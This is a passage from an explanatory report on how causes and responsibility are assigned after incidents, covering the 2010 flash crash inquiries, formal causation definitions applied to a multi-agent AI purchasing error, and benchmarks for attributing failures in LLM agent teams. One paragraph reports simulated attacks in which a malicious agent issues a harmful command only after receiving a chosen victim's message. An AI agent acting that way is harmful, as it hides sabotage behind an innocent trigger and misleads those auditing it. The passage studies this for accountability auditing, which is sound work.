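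The firm's point about the size of the order was stronger, because the preliminary report also noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. If so, a large sale was not enough by itself to cause a crash. This sale could still have been a but-for cause of this crash, because the earlier ones may not have taken place in a market so short of buyers. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the final report, that "there was no one culprit", and listed the nervous market and the shortage of buyers alongside the sale.

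Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed a more basic part of the official account, arguing that the seller had never submitted an order that could trade immediately. If every order had waited for a buyer, the program would seem much less likely to have forced the price down. Public data couldn't settle this, because CME does not publish who sent an order.

Menkveld and Yueshen had Waddell & Reed's own trading data, so they could check Nanex's claim that none of the seller's orders had traded at once. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data showed that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. A market order trades at once at the best price available. A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept, and it may trade at once or wait, depending on that price. Half of the seller's orders therefore traded at once, and some of the limit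 orders may have too.

Nanex was wrong about the orders, but this shows only that the seller could have pushed the price down. How far it did so is harder to establish, and Aldrich and colleagues tried to find out with a simulation. Two of its agents are fast traders that sell when the price has just dropped and buy when it has just risen. A third represents all other traders and trades more or less at random. Each run simulated about 17 minutes of trading and counted as a crash if the price swung by more than 5% within a minute. They ran the simulation 100 times at each setting, and then again with the third agent tilted towards selling, to imitate the large order.

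| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Crashes in 100 runs, no large seller | Crashes in 100 runs, with large seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 20% | 72 | 85 |
| 5% | 87 | 95 |

As Aldrich and colleagues say, the results are consistent with the official explanation. But the shortage of ordinary traders matters far more in this model than the large seller does. When ordinary traders get half of the turns, the market crashes in 53 of 100 runs even without a large seller. If the real market had worked like this, the sale would have made a crash more likely, but nobody could say whether the market would have crashed on 6 May without it. The model is also very simple, and Aldrich and colleagues say that other models could produce similar crashes.

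### Price signals between Chicago and New Jersey

Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed events in a small part of the market to the millisecond, although the SEC's advisers had said that a millisecond reconstruction was impossible. They used the complete order data for the E-mini at CME and for SPY at Nasdaq. Both exchanges set their clocks by GPS, and CME stamped its events to the millisecond.

They searched CME's records for every millisecond in which the E-mini's price changed. For each price change, they added up the shifts in Nasdaq orders for SPY near the current price in the milliseconds before and after. When the E-mini rose, they counted new orders to buy SPY and withdrawn orders to sell it. When the E-mini fell, they reversed the sign. They averaged the results so that chance movements would mostly cancel out, leaving any regular response.

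On 6 May, orders at Nasdaq began to shift 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. Light takes 3.77 milliseconds to cover the distance, so a shift any sooner than that could not have been caused by the price change. The measured delay is long enough for a signal to travel by cable and a program to react.

A lag alone does not show that one market was responding to the other, since both might have been reacting to the same news, with New Jersey a little slower. The best evidence against this explanation comes from 9 August 2011, CME's busiest day for messages, when Aldrich and colleagues found a lag of only 4 to 7 milliseconds. Since the crash, companies had opened a more direct cable and the first microwave links between the two markets. If the lag shrinks when the connection gets faster, New Jersey is probably reacting to information sent over it. The method does not show whether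 any particular order in New Jersey was a response, because the pattern appears only in the average.

For eight minutes after the five-second halt, orders at Nasdaq showed no regular relation to price changes in Chicago, and the earlier response did not return until about 2:55. A steady clock error can't explain this, because it would have shifted the response in time without removing it. Aldrich and colleagues offer two explanations. Heavy traffic may have broken the connection, or traders may have decided not to act on Chicago's prices. The exchanges' records look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need logs from the trading firms showing which prices their programs had received.

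The arbitrage that kept the E-mini and SPY in line had failed before the halt. Menkveld and Yueshen investigated whether such failures could make a market fragile enough to crash in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They put the breakdown at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and the return to normal at 2:53:33. Yueshen's summary for a general audience, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash.

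At the widest point, E-minis were over 1% cheaper than the equivalent price in SPY. Waddell & Reed, which many people blamed for the crash, was also one of its biggest losers. It kept selling in the cheaper E-mini market, at an estimated cost of between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

The breakdown can't have started the plunge, because by 2:44:27 the E-mini had already been falling steeply for more than two minutes. The breakdown may well have deepened the last part of the fall. It also came before most of the collapses in individual shares, and Menkveld and Yueshen's argument is strongest for those collapses. They call their evidence for the general mechanism "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

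The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. During the last minute before the halt, orders on Nasdaq still followed Chicago's prices within milliseconds, although prices in the two markets had drifted apart. Price information was still arriving, but too few traders were able or willing to close the gap. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrageurs had reached limits on their holdings, because in a market that only falls they would keep buying E-minis and never be able to sell them. This is a conjecture, but it fits what firms told the SEC about their risk limits.

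### Trade reports up to 90 seconds late

Aldrich and colleagues also made an unexpected finding about trade reporting in the same data. US exchanges send their trades to a shared public feed, and brokers must report any SPY trades they make away from the exchanges to the same feed. On 6 May, these off-exchange trades made up about 18% of SPY's volume. At the time, brokers had 90 seconds to report a trade before they had to label it late.

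From 2:42:45, some of these reports showed prices well above the current ones, apparently because they were old trades that had only just reached the feed. Current prices appeared in between, so the price of SPY on the feed jumped up and down several times a second. Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-second intervals in which the highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart. They found 878 on 6 May and no more than one on any of the other 33 days they sampled.

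To measure the delay, they compared when an old price appeared in the late reports with when SPY had actually traded at that price on Nasdaq. The delay grew steadily and reached 90 seconds just when the reports began to carry the label for late trades. This match strongly supports the estimate, because the calculation did not use the labels.

The late reports matter because of when they stopped being confusing:

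| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 2:42 | The E-mini starts to fall steeply |
| 2:42:45 | Old prices become visible in the public feed |
| 2:44:27 | Arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY breaks down |
| 2:45:28 | CME stops E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes |
| about 2:45:48 | The late reports pause for about five seconds, and the market then turns upward |
| 2:46:18 | Brokers' late reports begin to carry the label |

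According to the official account, the halt ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and rose only when brokers' late reports also paused. On one reading, trading programs had withdrawn because the delayed prices made their data look unreliable, and they came back when that problem cleared. The halt would then have helped mainly by giving brokers time to catch up with their reports. On the other reading, brokers fell behind because trading was so frantic, and the crash would have run the same course even if every report had been on time.

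Aldrich and colleagues could not say which reading was right, and they called their observations preliminary. The timing does not settle whether the old prices were only a symptom of the plunge. They became visible shortly after it began, but a delayed report stands out only once the price has moved, so the delay could have begun earlier without anyone being able to see it.

In the SEC's interviews, Berman's team asked firms about delays in the public feeds in general. Some had noticed them, but most of the firms that supplied the market with buyers and sellers relied on direct feeds from the exchanges, and for them the delays were "not really an issue". This makes it more likely that the late reports were a symptom. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same firms said they had feared a data fault, and a program may use a second feed to check the first. A log of what each program read,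 and when, would help a great deal in answering the question, but no exchange has one.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in the United Kingdom. The *Sarao criminal complaint* of February 2015 alleged that he had manipulated the price by spoofing, on 6 May 2010 and on many other days. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see a false picture of supply and demand. The CFTC (2015) filed a civil complaint that April, which described an automated system he had used to spoof.

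The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them with the price so that nobody would fill them. It said that on 6 May these orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million, and for a time made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders. By its account, other traders took them as a sign of heavy selling to come, and the price fell. The CFTC supported its case with an affidavit from Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, who had estimated how imbalances between buy and sell orders affect later prices.

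The finance professor Craig Pirrong argued that Hendershott's own estimates undermined the CFTC's claim, because the estimated effects were tiny next to the fall they were meant to explain, as Lofchie reports in *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*.

Aldrich and colleagues made their own estimate using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, including the day of the crash. They tested whether an excess of sell orders in one five-second period predicted a lower price in the next. Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh price steps. An imbalance of that size went with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), whereas the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash.

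This comparison somewhat overstates the case for Sarao, because the published figure of 0.0135 basis points is the effect over five seconds, and his orders stayed in the market for much longer. If the same effect had recurred every five seconds for an hour, it would have added up to almost 10 basis points, which is still only a fiftieth of the fall.

Even the small effect is doubtful. When Aldrich and colleagues left 6 May out of the sample, the estimate shrank by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant. Including the crash day strengthened the result because Sarao's orders were in the market on a day when the price plunged, whatever caused the plunge.

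The timing is also a problem for the government's case. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 1:40 p.m. Central time (2:40 Eastern), according to Hedgeweek, and the steepest part of the fall began a minute or two later. Those orders can't have been pushing the price down during that part of the fall, though buyers who had seen them earlier might already have left the market.

This evidence doesn't prove that Sarao made no difference. An average over 34 mostly ordinary days is weak evidence about a market with hardly any buyers left. CME showed all traders the waiting orders for ten price steps in each direction, so a program could have seen Sarao's orders and withdrawn because of them. Aldrich and colleagues concede that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post". They think it unlikely that the crash depended on him, and the evidence supports them, but settling the question would require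 the records of the programs that withdrew. They also point out that he had traded in the same way on many other days without a crash. His orders therefore weren't enough by themselves to cause one, as Waddell & Reed's earlier sales showed for that firm's selling, but they may still have mattered in combination with other factors.

No court had to decide whether Sarao caused the crash, because on 9 November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* reports that he admitted placing thousands of orders he did not intend to trade, inducing others to trade in thousands of instances, and making at least $12.8 million from it. It includes no admission that he caused the crash, but he did admit that his orders changed what other people did, which the exchange's data could not establish.

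The civil case ended the same month with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which required Sarao to pay more than $38 million. A critical commentary, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, quotes the order's paragraph on the crash. According to that paragraph, Sarao's actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity (traders could no longer find anyone to trade with), which contributed to the crash "in conjunction with other market events". All of these claims could be true even if Sarao contributed very little to the crash. The order is a settlement, so nobody tested them at a trial.

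In January 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for no more prison time because he had helped them identify other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash, and no one had shown much more than that.

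### The Treasury market in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Later inquiries into similar events did not settle on a single trigger either. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell 16 basis points and rebounded within about twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC examined the trading records of individual participants. In their joint report of July 2015, they found no single cause in the data and pointed to a combination of heavy trading and a shrinking supply of waiting orders.

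On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovered much of the loss. In January 2017 the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, a body of central bankers, reported that several factors had probably combined to cause the fall. They included the hour, when few people trade sterling, and selling by firms that had to hedge their options as the price fell. The committee had less complete data than the American agencies, because currencies trade through banks and platforms around the world and no central record links the trades. When investigators find no single trigger in such records, they can't easily tell whether there was none or whether it is missing from the data.

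## From order to cause: but-for tests, backup causes and responsibility

The flash crash investigators never had complete records. Suppose the investigator of the purchasing incident does, and knows all eight events, their true times and which version of the file each agent read. It still isn't obvious which events caused the company to buy 10,000 units instead of 1,000.

### The but-for test

English and American courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in tort and criminal law.

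The philosopher David Lewis turned the same idea into a general theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains his account, in which an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if both occurred and *e* would not have occurred without *c*. The two events must be distinct, so T's order can't be a cause of itself, and the outcome to explain is the company's obligation to pay for 10,000 units.

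Lewis also required the imagined change to leave earlier events unchanged. To find out what would have happened if M had refused, the investigator changes M's decision at 110 and works out what would have followed. It would be a mistake to argue that M would have refused only a correct request, so R must have written something different at 40. Lewis called this reasoning backtracking.

This analysis assumes that M approves whatever T asks for and that T never orders without approval. T's order and M's approval both pass the but-for test, because if either had not happened, the company would owe nothing. R's write fails the test. If R had not written 10,000, W would have found the figure missing at 50 and written it itself, T would have read it at 70, and the company would still have bought 10,000 units.

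That seems wrong, because T's log records that it read version 7, which R wrote, and W wrote nothing. If W's presence means that R's write was not a cause, and W was not a cause either because it did nothing, then the wrong figure in the order had no cause.

Philosophers use the term pre-emption for cases where one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The shot caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without it.

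The but-for verdict on R is still correct about prevention. Correcting R alone would not have prevented this bad purchase, and an engineer who wants to prevent the next one needs to know that.

The verdict also depends on what R would have done instead. In the actual incident, W would have written 10,000 whenever the file lacked that figure, even if this meant overwriting a correct 1,000. Suppose instead that W wrote 10,000 only when the file was empty. If R had written nothing, the company would still have bought 10,000 units, but if R had written 1,000, it would have bought 1,000. R's mistake would then have made a difference compared with writing the correct figure, but not compared with writing nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer and others conclude that a causal claim is incomplete until somebody names the alternative. Investigators can easily name it, and doing so prevents much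 confusion.

### Lewis's chains

Lewis dealt with pre-emption by counting an event as a cause if a chain of dependent events connects it to the effect. By 60, W has looked at the file and stood down. If version 7 had vanished from the file at that moment, T would have found no figure and ordered nothing. The purchase therefore depends on version 7 being there at 60, and version 7 depends on R's write. No such chain leads from W to the purchase, so R's write is a cause and W's standing by is not.

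This works only because W stood down before T read the file. Suppose W always writes its own 10,000 at 80 without looking, and T tries again if it finds no figure at 70. If version 7 had vanished at 60, T would have found W's figure on its next try and made the same request slightly later. The chain is broken, even though T used R's figure. Lewis twice revised his theory to handle such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was dissatisfied with his first revision, and critics objected that his second made far too many events count as causes.

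### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a different solution in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern made it simpler and stricter in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). To apply it, the investigator first describes the incident with variables and equations. Each equation gives a variable's value for any values of the variables it depends on, so the equations cover what the agents would have done as well as what they did.

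In the equations below, italic letters are variables, and each one is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | R writes 10,000 | *R* = 1 | 1 |
| *W* | W writes 10,000 | *W* = 1 − *R* | 0 |
| *F* | T finds 10,000 in the file | *F* = max(*R*, *W*) | 1 |
| *M* | M approves 10,000 | *M* = *F* | 1 |
| *T* | T orders 10,000 | *T* = min(*F*, *M*) | 1 |
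| *P* | The company must pay for 10,000 | *P* = *T* | 1 |

Let *X* be a suspected cause, which may be one event or several together, and *x* its actual value. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* really had the value *x*, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some other value *x*′, and some set of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if *X* had been *x*′ while those other variables kept their actual values. The set may be empty.
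3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

For R's write, the first condition holds because *R* and *P* are both 1. If *R* is set to 0 and nothing else is held fixed, *W* becomes 1, *F* stays at 1 and the company still has to pay, so R's write fails the ordinary but-for test, as before. If *R* is set to 0 while *W* is held at its actual value of 0, *F* is 0, so *M*, *T* and *P* are 0 as well, and the second condition holds. The third holds because a single event has no smaller part. R's write is therefore an actual cause of the purchase.

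W's inaction is not a cause, because the file would still have contained 10,000 if *W* had been 1, whichever other variables the investigator held fixed. M's approval and T's order are but-for causes, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause meets the definition, so both are causes. The third condition excludes candidate causes with irrelevant parts, such as "R wrote the figure and checked the weather".

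The definition also handles the case in which W writes at 80 without looking. The investigator adds a variable for whether T read W's figure and holds it at its actual value, 0. The investigator can get that value from T's log if the log records which version T read.

Before 2015, the definition let investigators set the other variables to values they never had, with extra conditions to prevent abuses. Halpern describes a case that defeated the 2001 version. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another one. A loads B's gun, but B never fires, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 definition excludes it, because A's loading makes no difference whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

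### The choice of model and the meaning of "normal"

Different equations can lead to different verdicts on the same incident. If an investigator leaves out W as a variable and records only that the file would have contained 10,000 in any case, nothing remains to hold fixed, and R's write no longer counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock proposed that a verdict should stay the same when further variables are added, and this smaller model fails that requirement. Hitchcock also wanted a model to include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is circular for anyone who hopes to define causation in non-causal terms. Investigators aren't trying to do that, so the circularity isn't a problem for them. They do have to publish their equations so that anyone who disagrees can identify which one is wrong.

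Another example that Halpern discusses raises a harder objection. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have added poison, so the victim was never in danger. But if the investigator holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies. By the definition, the antidote caused the victim to survive, which most people would deny.

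The purchasing incident has the same equations. W stands down only because R has written, just as the assassin adds poison only because of the antidote. The company overbuys if R writes or W doesn't stand down, just as the victim lives if the coffee contains the antidote or doesn't contain the poison. Anyone who accepts that R was a cause but denies that the antidote was one must be relying on something besides the equations. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded from other examples that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

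Halpern adds a ranking of imagined situations by how normal they are, and the investigator ignores any that are less normal than what really happened. He would rule out a world with poison and no antidote, because it contradicts the story. But the case against R relies on a world in which W finds the figure missing and, contrary to its instructions, does nothing. That also contradicts the story, so the same rule could clear R.

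Peter Menzies proposed holding the other variables at their most normal values instead of their actual ones. Poisoning coffee isn't normal, so the investigator assumes there was no poison, and the antidote makes no difference. If writing a wrong figure isn't normal either, the investigator assumes W writes nothing, and R's write makes a difference. This gives the expected answer in both cases, but only if "normal" means correct, because a backup that finds a figure missing normally writes one.

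Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer doubt that anyone can define "normal" clearly enough to settle such cases, and blame the conflicting verdicts on models that leave out too much. For incidents with good records, a more practical remedy is to require a route from the cause to the harm as well as a dependence between them. Du and Chen (2026) do this in *Audita*, a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents, by considering a message a possible cause only if it had an actual effect that carried through to the harm. R's figure passed from the file into T's request and T's order, as the version number proves. The antidote merely cancelled a danger that it had brought about.

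Researchers still use rival definitions of causation. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) starts from a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It adds the requirement that the cause make a difference. The choice of definition may matter less in practice than the literature suggests, because Du and Chen prove that their method agrees with Wright's test on every type of incident they study. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

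### When several agents cause the harm together

Three other agents, A, B and C, share a spending limit of $100,000 a day. Each places an order for $60,000, and the day's total comes to $180,000. Any two of the orders would have breached the limit.

No single order passes the but-for test, because the other two would have exceeded the limit without it. Holding variables at their actual values doesn't help, since the other two agents did order. But if A and B had both stayed out, C's $60,000 would have been within the limit. A's and B's orders together therefore meet the second condition, and they meet the third because neither order meets the second alone. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. In Halpern's terms, each pair is a cause and each order is part of a cause. Courts reach a similar result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they impose liability even when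 any two of three factors would have sufficed and no single one was necessary.

The sequence of the three orders does not matter if the harm is the total spent by the end of the day. If the harm is the moment spending first passed the limit, the last order came too late to contribute, so an investigator needs to know which order was last, and clock error matters again.

Unequal contributions are harder to handle. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms are enough, the two companies are a cause only jointly. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the only cause. Under earlier versions of the definition, whether the smaller polluter is also a cause in that last case depends on whether the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms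 instead.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the choice between "cause" and "not a cause" with a number. Count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If that number is *k*, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has degree 1, because changing one vote would have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

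| Event | Changes needed first | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| M's approval, T's order | 0 | 1 |
| R's write | 0 or 1 | 1 or 1/2 |
| W's inaction | not a cause | 0 |
| One of three $60,000 orders | 1 | 1/2 |
| One of ten $60,000 orders | 8 | 1/9 |

In the spending case, A's order becomes decisive if one other agent stays out, so *k* is 1. With ten such agents, eight of the others would have to stay out.

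R's degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator treats W. W actually wrote nothing, so holding it at that value counts as no change, and R's degree is 1. An investigator who finds it unreasonable to imagine a working backup doing nothing must first switch W off, which counts as one change and lowers R's degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two values for a similar example. A report that gives a degree of responsibility should therefore also give the model used to calculate it.

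The three spending agents' degrees of responsibility add up to 3/2, so a company can't use them directly as shares of a bill. They do correspond fairly well to ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple but-for model did.

### Cause, fault and liability

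M's approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the purchase, but this doesn't show that M did anything wrong. Whether it did depends on what M knew and what its job was.

Chockler and Halpern account for an agent's knowledge with a separate number, the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given what it believed before acting. Suppose M knew that 2% of T's requests contained an excessive figure. Approving such a request makes M fully responsible for the purchase, and approving a correct one causes no harm, so M's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If M had looked up the month's needs and still approved the request, its degree of blame would have been 1, because it would have known the figure was wrong. Lawyers often argue about this difference between what a defendant knew and what the defendant should have known.

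An agent's job determines which failures count against it. Du and Chen follow the law of negligence in asking what duty an agent had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted. M was at fault if it had to check quantities, but not if it only had to check that T was authorised to buy. When Du and Chen changed only the duties in their simulated incidents and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. The benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes an error to the checker that should have caught it. In the purchasing incident, that might be M instead of R.

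W is in the opposite position to M. It caused nothing, but it had the same wrong figure as R and would have used it, so it was just as defective and the company should still repair it.

Distinguishing cause from fault is even more important when agents are malicious. Du and Chen describe an attacker that gives a harmful command only if it has received a message from a chosen victim, and behaves well otherwise. The victim's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents of this attack and a related one, the victim was fully involved as a cause every time, but their method never assigned it fault because it had broken no duty.

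Legal liability also requires a cause in fact to be a "proximate" cause, under the two-part test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Courts explain "proximate" in various ways, for instance as requiring that the defendant could have foreseen the harm or that the harm did not come about in a freakish way. A later person can break the causal chain from an earlier wrongdoer by causing the harm deliberately, but not by being careless. That rule is about responsible human beings, so it is unclear how it would apply to M.

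Legal practice largely agrees with Halpern's definition on backup causes. When one party's action causes the harm before another's can, courts hold only the first party liable. Chockler and Halpern expected courts to hold the second party partly responsible too, but the encyclopedia's account is the better guide because it draws on decided cases. Courts do not reduce a wrongdoer's liability simply because others also caused the harm, so a degree of responsibility of 1/2 would not halve what a defendant owes.

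### What the agents would have done

The equation *W* = 1 − *R* describes what W would have done if R had written nothing. That never happened, so no log of the incident contains it.

Suppose instead that W's own calculation had given the correct 1,000, and its instructions were to leave any existing figure alone. W would still have read the file at 50 and done nothing, so every log entry, timestamp and vector clock would be the same. But if R had written nothing, W would have written 1,000 and the company would have bought the right amount, so R's write would now pass the but-for test. Because the records are identical in both cases, no method of ordering recorded events can show whether R's write passes the test.

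The investigator needs W's instructions, the version of its model and the data it would have used. Similarly, the dispute over Navinder Sarao's part in the flash crash remained open because nobody could establish what other traders' programs would have done without his orders.

With language models, even this information may give only a probability. Lewis extended his theory to such cases by proposing that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Suppose W writes 10,000 in 60 of 100 trials when it finds the figure missing. R's write then raised the chance of the bad purchase from about 60% to nearly 100%. But something can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it, as a backup that never acts can. Most work with structural equations assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility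 Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) is among the attempts to relax this assumption, and it also takes account of what each agent was capable of doing.

The calculation also soon takes too long. Du and Chen found that the work doubled with each additional candidate cause, and that their program could handle at most about eight candidates within a second. Because of the doubling, an hour would be enough for only about 20. An investigation of 1,200 agents would have to discard nearly all of them first, and the obvious way is to keep only events in the causal past of the harm. In the purchasing incident, that would discard W, because its read of the file is concurrent with T's order. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the company would not have bought 10,000 units without R's write.

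## Experiments on finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Checking every combination of possible causes takes too long for a large group of agents, so researchers instead give the log of a failed run to a language model or a smaller specialised program and have it identify the responsible agent and step. They call this task failure attribution. The runs usually come from tests with known answers, such as questions that require searching the web, so a failure means a wrong answer.

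### Which step counts as responsible

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the target that most later studies use. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, and leave everything before it unchanged. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error. In symbols, let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τ′ be the run after correcting agent *i* at step *t*. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if

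*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

This is the but-for test with the correct action as the alternative. Several agent-step pairs in one run can pass it, and Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest. That choice is a convention, because an early decisive error makes no more difference to the outcome than a late one. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend it in *StepFinder* by appealing to Occam's razor and the way early errors cascade. An engineer might reasonably prefer a later error that is easier to fix.

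Some failures contain no decisive error. In the earlier example of three agents with a shared spending limit, correcting any one order still leaves the total too high. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This rule can't single out an order in the example, because correcting any of the three reduces the overspending by the same amount.

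*Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead defines the responsible step as the first one after which failure is inevitable. If a checker misses an earlier error, the checker's step is the responsible one, because failure was still avoidable until then.

The two definitions give different answers for the purchasing incident. If R had written the correct 1,000, W would have overwritten it with 10,000, so R's write is not a decisive error. The earliest decisive error is W's decision to leave the file alone, if W should have replaced the wrong figure with 1,000. W was not a cause in the model used earlier with Halpern and Pearl's definition, but W's only alternative in that model was to write 10,000.

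Zhang and colleagues' exact wording could make R responsible again, because it allows the steps after the correction to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which might include stopping W from overwriting the file. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step.

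The point at which failure became inevitable depends on what the agents could still have done. If M had to check quantities, M missed its chance to prevent the failure when it gave approval at 110. If the only requirement is that no successful continuation remains, failure became inevitable with T's order at 150, because T could have held back until then. If every agent always responds the same way to the same input, only one continuation was ever possible, so the rule always picks the first step in the log.

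| Rule | Responsible step |
|---|---|
| Earliest correction that works, with later steps corrected too | R's write |
| Earliest correction that works, with later steps left to run | W leaving the file alone |
| Failure inevitable, given that M must check quantities | M's approval |
| Failure inevitable, given that T could still hold back | T's order |

Any of the four agents can be responsible, depending on the rule for assigning responsibility. An accuracy figure for failure attribution therefore means little without the rule it is based on.

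### The 2025 baseline

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps, a program assembled a separate team of agents for each question. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers designed by hand, and average about 29 steps.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each run. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes a run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed.

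The experiments then tested three ways of having a language model do the same job. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the Magentic-One runs, no method named the correct step more than 8.77% of the time.

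On the short logs, all three methods score below random guessing, which picks the right step 19.1% of the time in the comparison by Liao and colleagues. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that step accuracy on this benchmark falls from around 15% for logs of ten steps to almost zero for logs of about a hundred.

The low step accuracy was partly due to the prompts and the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short version of the experts' instructions. They also reviewed 29 of the labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

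Many of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, two agents were at fault together. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents, told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated rather than reporting the problem. A benchmark that accepts only one answer can list only one of these agents as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead labels failures from several perspectives and combines the results.

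### What fuller records add

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full input each one received. If T asks to buy 10,000 units, such a log can't show whether T read that figure or made it up. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that this gap makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with every prompt, message and tool result that went into each step. It also records each system's setup, including its agents and tools. Experts labelled the runs independently before discussing them, and their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

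The researchers gave an AI agent the complete records and then removed parts of them:

| Records available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system setup | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
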